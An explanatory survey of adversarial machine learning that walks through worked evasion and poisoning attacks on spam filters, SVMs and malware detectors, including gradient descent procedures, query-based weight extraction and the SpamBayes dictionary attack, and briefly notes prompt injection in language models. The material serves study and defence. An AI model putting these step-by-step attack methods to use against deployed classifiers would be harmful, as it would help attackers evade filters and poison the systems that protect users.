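# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models: evasion, poisoning, transfer and the case for continuous oversight

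## What a learned classifier is and how it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and of defences against them. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from data. To build a spam filter, for example, an engineer collects emails that people have already sorted and runs a procedure that extracts a rule from them, rather than writing the rule by hand. Adversarial attacks make models fail by exploiting what *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls their "statistical, data-based nature". In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the rule gets wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data from which the model learns. Spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems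 are long-standing targets, and the language models behind chatbots are newer ones.

What that phrase means is easiest to see in a spam filter small enough to work out by hand.

### From sorted examples to a rule

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate. It works on numbers, so the filter first turns an email into a list of them, called features. A common choice is one feature for each word in a vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. From the features the classifier computes a score, and the formula for the score is its decision function. In the simplest kind, a linear classifier, the formula is a weighted sum:

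$$g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + w_0$$

Each $x_i$ is a feature, each $w_i$ is the weight on that feature, and $w_0$ is a constant added to every message's total. A positive weight counts towards spam and a negative one against it. If the total is above a threshold, the email goes to the spam folder. Filters this simple have been used on a large scale. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (2010) describes a linear classifier that gave a "spamminess" score to each of some 504 million English web pages.

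The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000) sets it at a spam probability of 0.999 for a case where blocking one legitimate message is as bad as letting 999 spam messages through, and at 0.9 where the sender of a blocked message can resend it.

The weights come from training. An algorithm takes emails labelled with their correct classes and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's scores are on those emails. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The word "meeting" gets a negative weight, which counts in a message's favour, because it appears more often in the legitimate emails, not because anyone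 chose that weight.

Each email can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is where the classifier switches from one class to the other. For a linear classifier with two features it is a straight line, while for a neural network it can take almost any shape. An attacker wants the shortest way across the boundary and can use the gradient to look for it. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, but an attacker leaves the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the score with respect to the email's features. It gives the direction in which a small change to the email raises the score fastest, and the opposite direction lowers it fastest. For a linear classifier this gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every email. For a neural network it differs from one email to the next, but an attacker can still compute it. Biggio, Corona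 and colleagues (2013) evaded neural networks this way in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*.

Low loss on the training emails is evidence of low loss on future emails only if the future emails resemble the training emails. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) points out that almost all learning algorithms rest on this assumption, and adapts Goodhart's law to warn that "when a model becomes a target, it starts to be vulnerable." The assumption does little harm in translation or the game of Go, but it fails in spam filtering because spammers see the results and change what they send.

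### Goal, knowledge and capability

Calling a classifier vulnerable means little unless we specify the attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) extends this scheme to neural networks.

An attacker may want to get a bad input accepted while everything else runs normally, which security engineers call an integrity violation. Or the attacker may want to make the system useless to the people who rely on it, which is called an availability violation. For instance, an attacker could cause a filter to send so much real mail to the spam folder that users switch it off. Either kind of attack can target one particular message or as many as possible. Attackers can also extract private training data or steal a copy of the model, but those attacks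 are a separate subject.

An attacker may know some or all of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights and whatever feedback the classifier gives. A white-box attack assumes access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker lacks that access but can often send inputs and observe the outputs. Many cases lie in between. Few real attackers know everything, but white-box analysis shows a defender the worst case, and secrecy tends to be a poor defence. Kloft and Laskov (2010) observe in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that someone who can listen to the network traffic a detector learns from can train nearly the same detector. Biggio and Roli similarly point out that even an attacker who supposedly knows nothing about a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

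Capability is what separates evasion from poisoning. An evasion attacker can change only the inputs to a finished model. If the change makes the model err while the true class stays the same, the altered input is an adversarial example. A poisoning attacker can insert or alter training data, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. (A backdoor uses both powers, planting a trigger in training and presenting it later.)

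The attacker's capability is also limited, since a rewritten spam message must still advertise something and malware must still run. Researchers express such limits as a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. The budget might limit how much any pixel's value can change in an image, or how many words a spammer can add or disguise in an email.

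### A worked evasion attack

Suppose training has produced a spam filter that gives each message a score. It adds 2 if the message contains "free" and 3 if it contains "winner", subtracts 2 for each occurrence of "meeting", and always subtracts 1. It marks any message that scores above 0 as spam. A spammer whose message contains "free" and "winner" starts adding "meeting" at the bottom.

| Message | Sum | Score | Class |
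|---|---|---|---|
| "free", "winner" | 2 + 3 − 1 | 4 | spam |
| with "meeting" once | 4 − 2 | 2 | spam |
| with "meeting" twice | 4 − 4 | 0 | legitimate |
| with "meeting" three times | 4 − 6 | −2 | legitimate |

Two additions are just enough, because they bring the score to 0 and the filter catches only scores above 0. The third adds a margin in case the filter's owner lowers the threshold. At a threshold of −1, the filter catches the message with two additions but still passes the one with three. This is why Biggio, Corona and colleagues have their attacker push the score as low as the budget allows rather than stop as soon as the message passes.

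The spammer could also disguise words that raise the score. Writing "winner" as "w1nner" removes 3 points and leaves a score of 1; disguising "free" as well brings it to −1. If the filter records only whether each word is present and the spammer can make a fixed number of changes, the best plan is to go through the vocabulary from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, adding absent words with negative weights and disguising present words with positive ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli ran this attack on a public collection of real email. They trained eight linear classifiers on 10,000 messages and tested them on the next 10,000. After 30 to 50 word changes per message, depending on the classifier, all the spam in the test set passed as legitimate. The eight had performed about equally well in ordinary accuracy tests with no attack, but under attack some failed much sooner than others.

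The attacker in that experiment knew every weight and altered the lists of features directly, without composing emails that anyone would want to read. It isn't hard to work out the weights, though, if a filter returns its scores. In the toy filter, an empty message scores −1 and a message containing only "meeting" scores −3, so the word's weight is −2. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) applies much the same method to a neural network filter, submitting each word alone and recording the spam probability, which takes one query per word.

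Adding innocent words helps the spammer because "meeting" has a negative weight, so removing negative weights stops the attack. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tests filters whose weights cannot go below zero, which means that adding a word can never lower a score. Disguising "free" and "winner" would still fool a toy filter built this way, and the filter could no longer use "meeting" as evidence that a message is legitimate.

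### A worked poisoning attack

A simple filter might measure one quantity in each message, such as the number of links, and set its threshold midway between the average for legitimate mail and the average for spam. If ten legitimate messages average 2 and the spam averages 8, the threshold is 5, so the filter catches a spam message that scores 5.5.

The attacker inserts two messages at 14 into the training data with the label "legitimate", perhaps by sending them to accounts the attacker controls and clicking "not spam". The ten honest messages add up to 20 and the two new ones to 28, so the average over all twelve is 48/12 = 4. The midpoint between 4 and 8 is 6, so the spam at 5.5 now passes, although the attacker has not changed it.

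Two false messages in twelve is a large share. Among 1,000 legitimate messages averaging 2, the same pair would move the threshold only from 5 to about 5.01. The existing filter would also classify a message at 14 as spam, and a careful operator might discard any "legitimate" label that contradicts the current rule. A patient attacker can get around this check by moving the threshold gradually. Two messages at exactly 5 count as legitimate and shift the threshold to 5.25. Two more at 5.25 shift it to about 5.45, and a third pair at the new threshold takes it past 5.6. This attack needs six messages instead of two, but the filter would classify each one as legitimate under the rule in force when it was added.

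Kloft and Laskov analysed this gradual version for a detector that learns the average of normal network traffic and raises an alarm at anything too far from it. The attacker can add data but not edit existing data, and places each new point at the edge of what the detector accepts, to move the average towards the attack they want to get through. If the detector keeps all its past data, each new point moves the average less than the one before (as in the toy filter, where the steps shrink from 0.25 to 0.20 to 0.16), and the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance to cover. A detector that keeps only a fixed number of points adapts better to legitimate changes in the traffic, but the number the attacker needs then grows only in proportion to the distance. Kloft and Laskov also proved that if the operator can cap the attacker's share of the traffic, the cap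 can put a strict limit on how far the average will move.

### Why a learned rule is hard to patch

Both programs worked as written. The word filter added its weights correctly, and the other filter computed the correct average and midpoint, so a line-by-line code review would find no errors. "Meeting" really is more common in legitimate mail, and an average is a reasonable summary of data that nobody has tampered with. An attacker exploits learned behaviour by taking a regularity like these, which held in the data, and arranging a case in which the program applies it correctly but reaches the wrong answer.

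An ordinary software bug, unlike a weakness in a learned classifier, can often be traced to specific code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site runs them. The programmer can find the line that mixes user input with commands and replace it with a parameterised query, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that this flaw is now rare in websites. He doubts that its counterpart in language models, where hidden text in a document makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, will ever be fixed as completely, because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

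*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) explains that a programmer can often fix a traditional vulnerability with a small, local change to the code, whereas a learned model rarely has a local mistake to correct because its behaviour comes from data. Suppose the owner of the word filter deletes the weight on "meeting". The spammer switches to "agenda", "invoice" or another word the filter associates with real mail, and some real mail about meetings now lands in the spam folder. The closest equivalent to a patch is retraining, which can be expensive. Lohn and Hoffman cite a flaw that OpenAI found in the training data of its GPT-3 language model and left in place because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

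Security institutions have had some trouble fitting this into their procedures. In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published a vulnerability note on the misclassifications that attackers can force in neural networks. Such notes normally concern a particular product, but here CERT/CC listed no vendor, called the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm", and reported no specific practical solution. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the weakness in place. By these definitions, CERT/CC could offer only mitigations, and it recommended training on attacked inputs and adding layers of protection around the model.

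It is sometimes unclear whether an attack has taken place. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who defeats a face recognition system by wearing sunglasses. SQL injection plainly breaks what the programmer intended, but a learned classifier has no comparable written specification. It has only examples, which may not settle whether wearing sunglasses counts as an attack.

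The difference between attacks on AI and traditional cyberattacks is easy to overstate. The Belfer Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, called attacks on AI "fundamentally different", arguing that traditional cyberattacks come from human mistakes in code. But machine learning software contains such mistakes too. *Summoning Demons* (2017) reports several in widely used open-source libraries, some of which could have let an attacker skew what a model learns, and the maintainers patched them. Conventional computing also has flaws that nobody can patch. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point to Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and to the insecure protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks and is too entrenched to replace. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure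 policies, still treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are a distinct kind.

Someone who learns of an ordinary software bug can usually wait for a patch and install it. If the weakness lies in a classifier's learned rule, the owner often has to choose between switching the system off and running it with a known weakness. Musser and colleagues expect many owners to keep running it.

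## 2004 to 2012: spam filters and the first poisoning attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the term stationarity for the assumption that a model's later inputs come from the same probability distribution as its training data. In the early 2000s, email seemed to satisfy this assumption. The standard filter was naive Bayes, which compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then multiplies the resulting ratios as if words occurred independently. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so naive Bayes is a linear classifier, like the toy word filter above. Paul Graham, the programmer who had made the method popular, reported a filtering rate of over 99.7% for his own filter in *So Far, So Good* (2003). *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) treated the last tenth of a percent as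 the remaining problem.

Spammers then added innocent words and disguised incriminating ones, and when filter makers caught up, they moved on to other tricks. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting the whole text inside an attached image, where word filters could not read it. Filter makers then used software to extract text from images, so spammers covered the images with random noise.

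In many fields the data changes over time, and some learning algorithms adapt to this. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain that these algorithms are not enough against spam because they don't account for changes that depend on the classifier. Spammers change their mail in response to what the filter catches.

### Finding the words that get through

Graham argued in 2002 that spammers would have trouble finding good words to add, because the words that best mark a message as legitimate are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which differ from person to person. John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, tried two attacks on his own filter and presented them at a conference at MIT in January 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming,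 2006) reports that only 0.04% of these messages got through.

His second attack used feedback. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that showed him whether the message had arrived. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in the messages that had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words, including "Berkshire" and "Marriott", that could get a spam message past the first filter. Someone replying in a 2004 mailing-list thread, *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott.

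Spammers could therefore find the useful words, which Graham had thought impossible, although he was right that those words are personal. The search took a lot of work, however, and a mail program that refuses to load remote images stops it. An easier trick, described in the mailing-list reply but rarely used by spammers, was to send the spam as an answer to something the victim had posted on a public list and include the original text, so that the victim's own writing supplied the good words.

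### Classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a mathematical game. The spammer gains something for each spam message that passes and loses something for each change made to a message. The filter's owner loses a little when spam passes and much more when the filter blocks legitimate mail. The spammer looks for the changes with the smallest total loss that lower a message's score enough for the filter to classify it as legitimate. If that loss exceeds the gain from a delivered message, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

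They tested this on a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

The filter's best reply is to work backwards. For each incoming message $x'$, it considers every spam message $x$ that the spammer would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

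$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the spammer's best altered version of $x$, which may be $x$ itself. The filter now treats a legitimate-looking message as probable spam if it is exactly what a spammer would produce by disguising spam with little effort. With this correction, the filter missed 93 spam messages under the word-adding attack, one fewer than with no attack, and blocked no legitimate mail. Under the synonym attack, it missed 164.

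The recovery depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. In the toy filter of the previous section, two additions of "meeting" were just enough to get the message through, so the corrected filter would catch that version. The correction doesn't apply to a message with a third "meeting", because a cost-minimising spammer would not make an unnecessary change. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that nobody has tampered with the training data.

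In one experiment, the spammer and the filter took turns adapting for many rounds, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels instead of settling. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam and stopped helping it get past the filter, so the spammer dropped them. The filter soon counted them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the cycle restarted.

### The price of a blind search

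A real spammer does not know the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much an attacker could achieve with only one spam message, one legitimate message and the ability to send test emails to an account behind the filter. Each test reveals only whether the filter blocked the email. The attacker wants to get the spam through while adding or disguising as few words as possible.

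Their algorithm starts from the legitimate message, which passes the filter, and treats every difference between it and the spam as a change the attacker has made. It undoes changes one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes, and also tries replacing two changes with a single new one. It stops when neither step works. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear filter with present-or-absent features, the result needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. If some passing message had fewer than half as many, at least one of its changes would lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the algorithm would have found that swap. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, because the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the filter by working out whether each word counts for or against spam,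 which can be computationally intractable.

They trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The simulated attacker used one of three word lists.

| Attacker's word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
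| 1,000 common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half the evasions were within 17% of the minimum change needed to get past the filter, and the worst exceeded that minimum by 50%. These figures leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's classification. Sending thousands of near-identical test emails is also conspicuous, and Barreno and colleagues suggested that a defender might detect such probing as a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary.

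Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learned about a filter would still help after the filter was retrained. In a companion study that Graham-Cumming summarises, they found that retraining stopped all the attacks they tried, even when the new training data contained attack messages. Graham-Cumming advised retraining regularly and giving spammers no feedback.

### Why retraining opens a way in

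Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls that most filter developers had trusted Bayesian filters to fight spam for them because the filters adapted. But a filter can adapt only by learning from new mail, which anyone can send, so retraining also fits the model to messages an attacker has sent in order to change it. Barreno and colleagues note that any model that learns continuously changes its rule by design, which gives an attacker a chance to shape the change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

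Their taxonomy of attacks has three axes and is a precursor of the scheme of goal, knowledge and capability described above. Their running example is a network intrusion detector.

- **Influence.** Causative attacks are what later writers mostly call poisoning, such as sending the detector traffic from which it will learn a worse rule. Exploratory attacks look for mistakes in the finished model, as Lowd and Meek's spammer does with test emails.
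- **Specificity.** A targeted attacker wants one particular intrusion to get through. An indiscriminate attacker is content with any intrusion that does.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the detector. An availability attack might make it reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator turns it off.

Any choice on one axis can go with any choice on the others. Dalvi's spammer, for example, mounts an exploratory, indiscriminate attack on integrity.

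Retraining only on inputs that the model already accepts makes gradual poisoning more expensive but does not prevent it. Barreno and colleagues calculated the cost for a simple version of the detector that Kloft and Laskov later studied. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points and the attacker supplies all the new ones, moving the centre of the accepted region by $D$ times its radius takes at least

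$$N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

points. With 1,000 honest points, that comes to about 1,700 attack points for one radius and 6,400 for two.

Early attacks on spam filters also took a lot of effort. Graham-Cumming tested a filter that retrained on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He fed it spam messages, each containing one made-up word, so that every real spam word would make up a smaller share of the spam vocabulary and count for less. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and called the attack impractical.

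### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

A poisoner does much better by making the filter block legitimate mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. They also assumed that the attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the attack emails are always labelled as spam in the training data.

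The attack emails are correctly labelled as spam, which makes them hard to exclude from the training data. An organisation that trains on all its mail will include them. If people label the mail by hand, they will rightly mark the attack emails as spam. Even an organisation that trains only on the filter's mistakes is exposed, since the attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter gets wrong.

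SpamBayes gives each word a spam score based on how often it occurs in each kind of mail:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p}{p + q}$$

Here $p$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and $q$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" occurs in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, strong evidence of legitimate mail. If the attacker sends 101 emails that all contain "invoice", the score rises to 0.52 and the word counts slightly towards spam. (SpamBayes also smooths the scores of rare words, which hardly matters here.)

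An attacker who doesn't know which words the victim's correspondents use can try to cover them all with a dictionary attack, in which each email contains tens of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues tried a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails based on the Usenet list, about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. A user who loses that much real mail has little reason to keep the filter on, and turning it off lets all the spam in.

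Barreno and colleagues cite Kearns and Li's theorem that a learner can in general keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$ only if the attacker controls less than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training data. For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. Some damage from a 1% attacker may therefore be unavoidable, but SpamBayes suffered far more than that. The attacker also sent much more text than the 1% figure suggests. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail together, and a filter operator who checked message length would have noticed.

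A focused attack is less conspicuous because it aims to block one email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a client to miss a competitor's bid and sends the client spam containing the competitor's name, products and staff. With 300 attack emails against a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target email changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

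They also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before accepting a message for training, the operator trains small filters with and without it and compares their mistakes on other mail. In a small preliminary test, this caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not detect the focused emails, because the mail they damage had not yet arrived to be tested.

Spammers do not seem to have adopted these methods. In a 2004 report that Justin Mason co-wrote, adding common English words to the spam in the training data cut a filter's precision (the share of blocked mail that really is spam) from 84% to 67% in one test. When the SpamBayes paper appeared, Mason (2008) noted its similarity to that report in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, and wrote that he hadn't seen spammers using such attacks.

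### Choosing the most damaging point

The dictionary attack exploits the way SpamBayes counts words. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, published in 2012, replaced this kind of insight with a calculation. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, allowing some violations. Its decision function is

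$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j\, K(x_j, x) + b$$

Each $x_j$ is a training example with label $y_j$, either +1 or −1. The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $\alpha_j$. Many of the weights can be zero, so a few examples near the boundary determine where it lies.

The attacker wants to add one point $x_c$, with a label of the attacker's choosing, that does the most harm. To measure harm, the attacker sets aside $m$ correctly labelled validation examples and solves

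$$\max_{x_c}\; L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Each term is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows as the example moves towards and then past it. The subscript in $f_{x_c}$ indicates that the SVM has been retrained with the poison point included, which makes poisoning a two-level optimisation problem. At the inner level, the defender's algorithm finds the weights that minimise the training loss. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the poison point that maximises the retrained model's loss on clean data.

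Retraining at every possible position of $x_c$ would be hopeless for an image with hundreds of pixels. The attacker needs the gradient of $L$, and so needs to know how the trained weights would respond to a slight movement of the poison point. Biggio and colleagues obtained this from conditions that every trained SVM satisfies. The examples that lie exactly on the margin have $y_i f(x_i) = 1$, and the sum of all the $\alpha_j y_j$ is zero. After a tiny movement of $x_c$, retraining must restore both equalities. Differentiating them gives

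$$Q_{ss}\,\partial\alpha_s + y_s\,\partial b = -\alpha_c\,\partial Q_{sc}, \qquad y_s^{\top}\,\partial\alpha_s = 0$$

where $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, $s$ stands for the examples on the margin and $c$ for the poison point. These are ordinary linear equations. Their solution gives the change in the weights and the constant without any retraining, and the chain rule turns that into the gradient of $L$. The attack then runs as follows:

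1. Copy an example from the class to be damaged and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss and move the point a small step in the direction that raises it.
4. Update the SVM and repeat until the loss stops rising appreciably.

The steps must be small because the equations hold only while the same examples remain on the margin. The procedure may also stop at a local maximum rather than the most harmful point overall.

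Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on linear SVMs trained with 100 images to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0). In their example runs, a single poison image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with a mislabelled digit, which did significantly less damage before the attack modified it. In the run for 7 and 1, the attack gradually straightened the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 until the image looked like a blurred mixture of the two digits.

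One image in about a hundred is again roughly 1% of the data, but the training set was tiny and the results varied considerably between runs. The attacker also knew the whole training set, although Biggio and colleagues note that a similar set from the same source could replace it. They regarded control of the label as an important practical limitation. Users of a spam filter decide what counts as spam, so an attacker cannot simply mislabel a message. The SpamBayes attack avoids this problem because it works with correct labels. Later poisoning research kept the two-level formulation, which applies to any model if the attacker can calculate or estimate how it responds to a change in its training data.

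### The remaining hope for non-linear models

By 2012 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade. Some tried to spread the weight more evenly across words, so that a spammer would have to change more of them. Support was also growing for the idea that non-linear classifiers might be inherently safer. Barreno and colleagues had suggested in 2006 that if a classifier first maps its inputs into an abstract space, an attacker who knows the boundary there may still find it computationally hard to construct an input that crosses it.

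An experiment soon appeared to confirm this. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a malware detector and evaluated it on about 600,000 real PDF files. They tested evasion strategies against an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which measures similarity by distance and can produce a curved boundary. The most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They called this robustness surprising and could not explain it rigorously, but suspected that the kernel's transformation was "mathematically hard to invert".

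Biggio and Roli later objected that the attack was designed for linear classifiers and was too simple to fool a non-linear one, so its failure was little evidence of how well an attack designed for non-linear classifiers would work. An attacker who can follow the gradient does not need to invert the transformation. The 2012 poisoning paper had already computed gradients through the same kind of kernel, on artificial two-dimensional data, and suggested that the technique might also help with evasion.

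## 2013 to 2018: evasion by following the model's gradient

Biggio and Roli, of the University of Cagliari in Italy, read about Šrndić and Laskov's malware detector and wondered how it would perform against an attacker who followed the gradient of its decision function. In 2013 they and six others, including Šrndić and Laskov, published an attack designed for non-linear classifiers.

### Descent within a budget

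The attacker starts from a malicious sample $x^0$ and looks for the altered version with the lowest score:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $g$ is the decision function, which is positive for malicious samples and negative for legitimate ones, $d$ is a distance measure, and $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget.

No simple formula solves this for a non-linear classifier in general, so Biggio and colleagues search step by step:

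1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current sample.
2. Move the sample a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If the sample is now further than $d_{\max}$ from the original, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until a step lowers the score by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

(The published pseudocode has the subtraction in step 4 the wrong way round and would halt after the first step that lowers the score.)

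The method needs only a score with a computable gradient. For an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the kind that Šrndić and Laskov had tested, the gradient is

$$\nabla g(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}\,(x - x_i)$$

Each term points along the line between the sample and one training example. A descent step moves the sample away from malicious examples and towards legitimate ones. The exponential shrinks with distance, at a rate set by $\gamma$, so nearby examples have the most influence.

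Descent can go wrong where training data is sparse, because few examples constrain the score there. The sample may stall in an empty region with its score still positive. It may also reach a negative score that the attacker cannot rely on, if the attacker is working from an imperfect copy of the classifier. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples, and minimise

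$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{legitimate}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The function $k$ is largest when $x$ is close to $x_i$, so the sum estimates how densely the attacker's $n$ legitimate samples cluster around $x$. The constant $h$ sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term, which is called mimicry after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic. Mimicry moves the sample along a less direct path, so it may need more changes to reach the same score.

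An attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier computes $g$ directly. In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but does not have the weights or the training data. This attacker collects similar samples, labels them with the target classifier, trains a surrogate on the labeled samples and runs the descent on the surrogate.

### Turning a 3 into a 7

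The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 784 pixels (28 × 28). Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 gray levels in total, about as much as turning 20 black pixels white. Each step changed it by 10 gray levels.

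Without mimicry, the score fell quickly and the SVM reliably accepted images that looked only faintly like a 7. With $\lambda = 10$, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. A person might hesitate to call that image a 3, which makes it a doubtful adversarial example, because the true class is supposed to stay the same. This problem doesn't arise with malware, because a file that runs malicious code remains malicious whatever else it contains.

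### Malware in PDF files

For a more realistic test, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They split these at random into a training set and a test set of 500 files each, repeated the split five times and averaged the results. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a PDF's internal structure.

Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but appending one is easy. The attacker was therefore only allowed to increase the keyword counts, with a budget of up to 50 added keywords. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of benign files. That is roughly one file, since each test set had about 250 benign files, so the exact evasion rates are less reliable than the large differences between classifiers.

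Linear SVMs almost always failed after 5 to 10 keyword additions. Their gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack raises the count of one keyword until it reaches a cap and then starts on the next. The first keyword was usually /Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing on the web. SVMs with an RBF kernel withstood more additions, but they also failed when the attack was allowed enough of them. Attacks using a surrogate trained on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, worked nearly as well as attacks with perfect knowledge of the target.

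Neural networks appeared much safer. The ones in this test had a single hidden layer and squeezed their output into the range from 0 to 1 with a logistic function. By the chain rule, the gradient of such a score contains the factor

$$g(x)\,\bigl(1 - g(x)\bigr)$$

This factor is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 and only about 0.001 when the score is 0.999. The score is therefore almost flat for files that the network confidently classifies as malicious, so a step there barely lowers it and the search stops. Mimicry gives the search a direction even where the score is flat. With $\lambda = 500$, it moved the files towards legitimate ones until the score began to slope, and most of the networks' apparent protection disappeared. Researchers later called this kind of false security "gradient masking". Against linear SVMs, which had a useful slope everywhere, mimicry only made the attack less successful.

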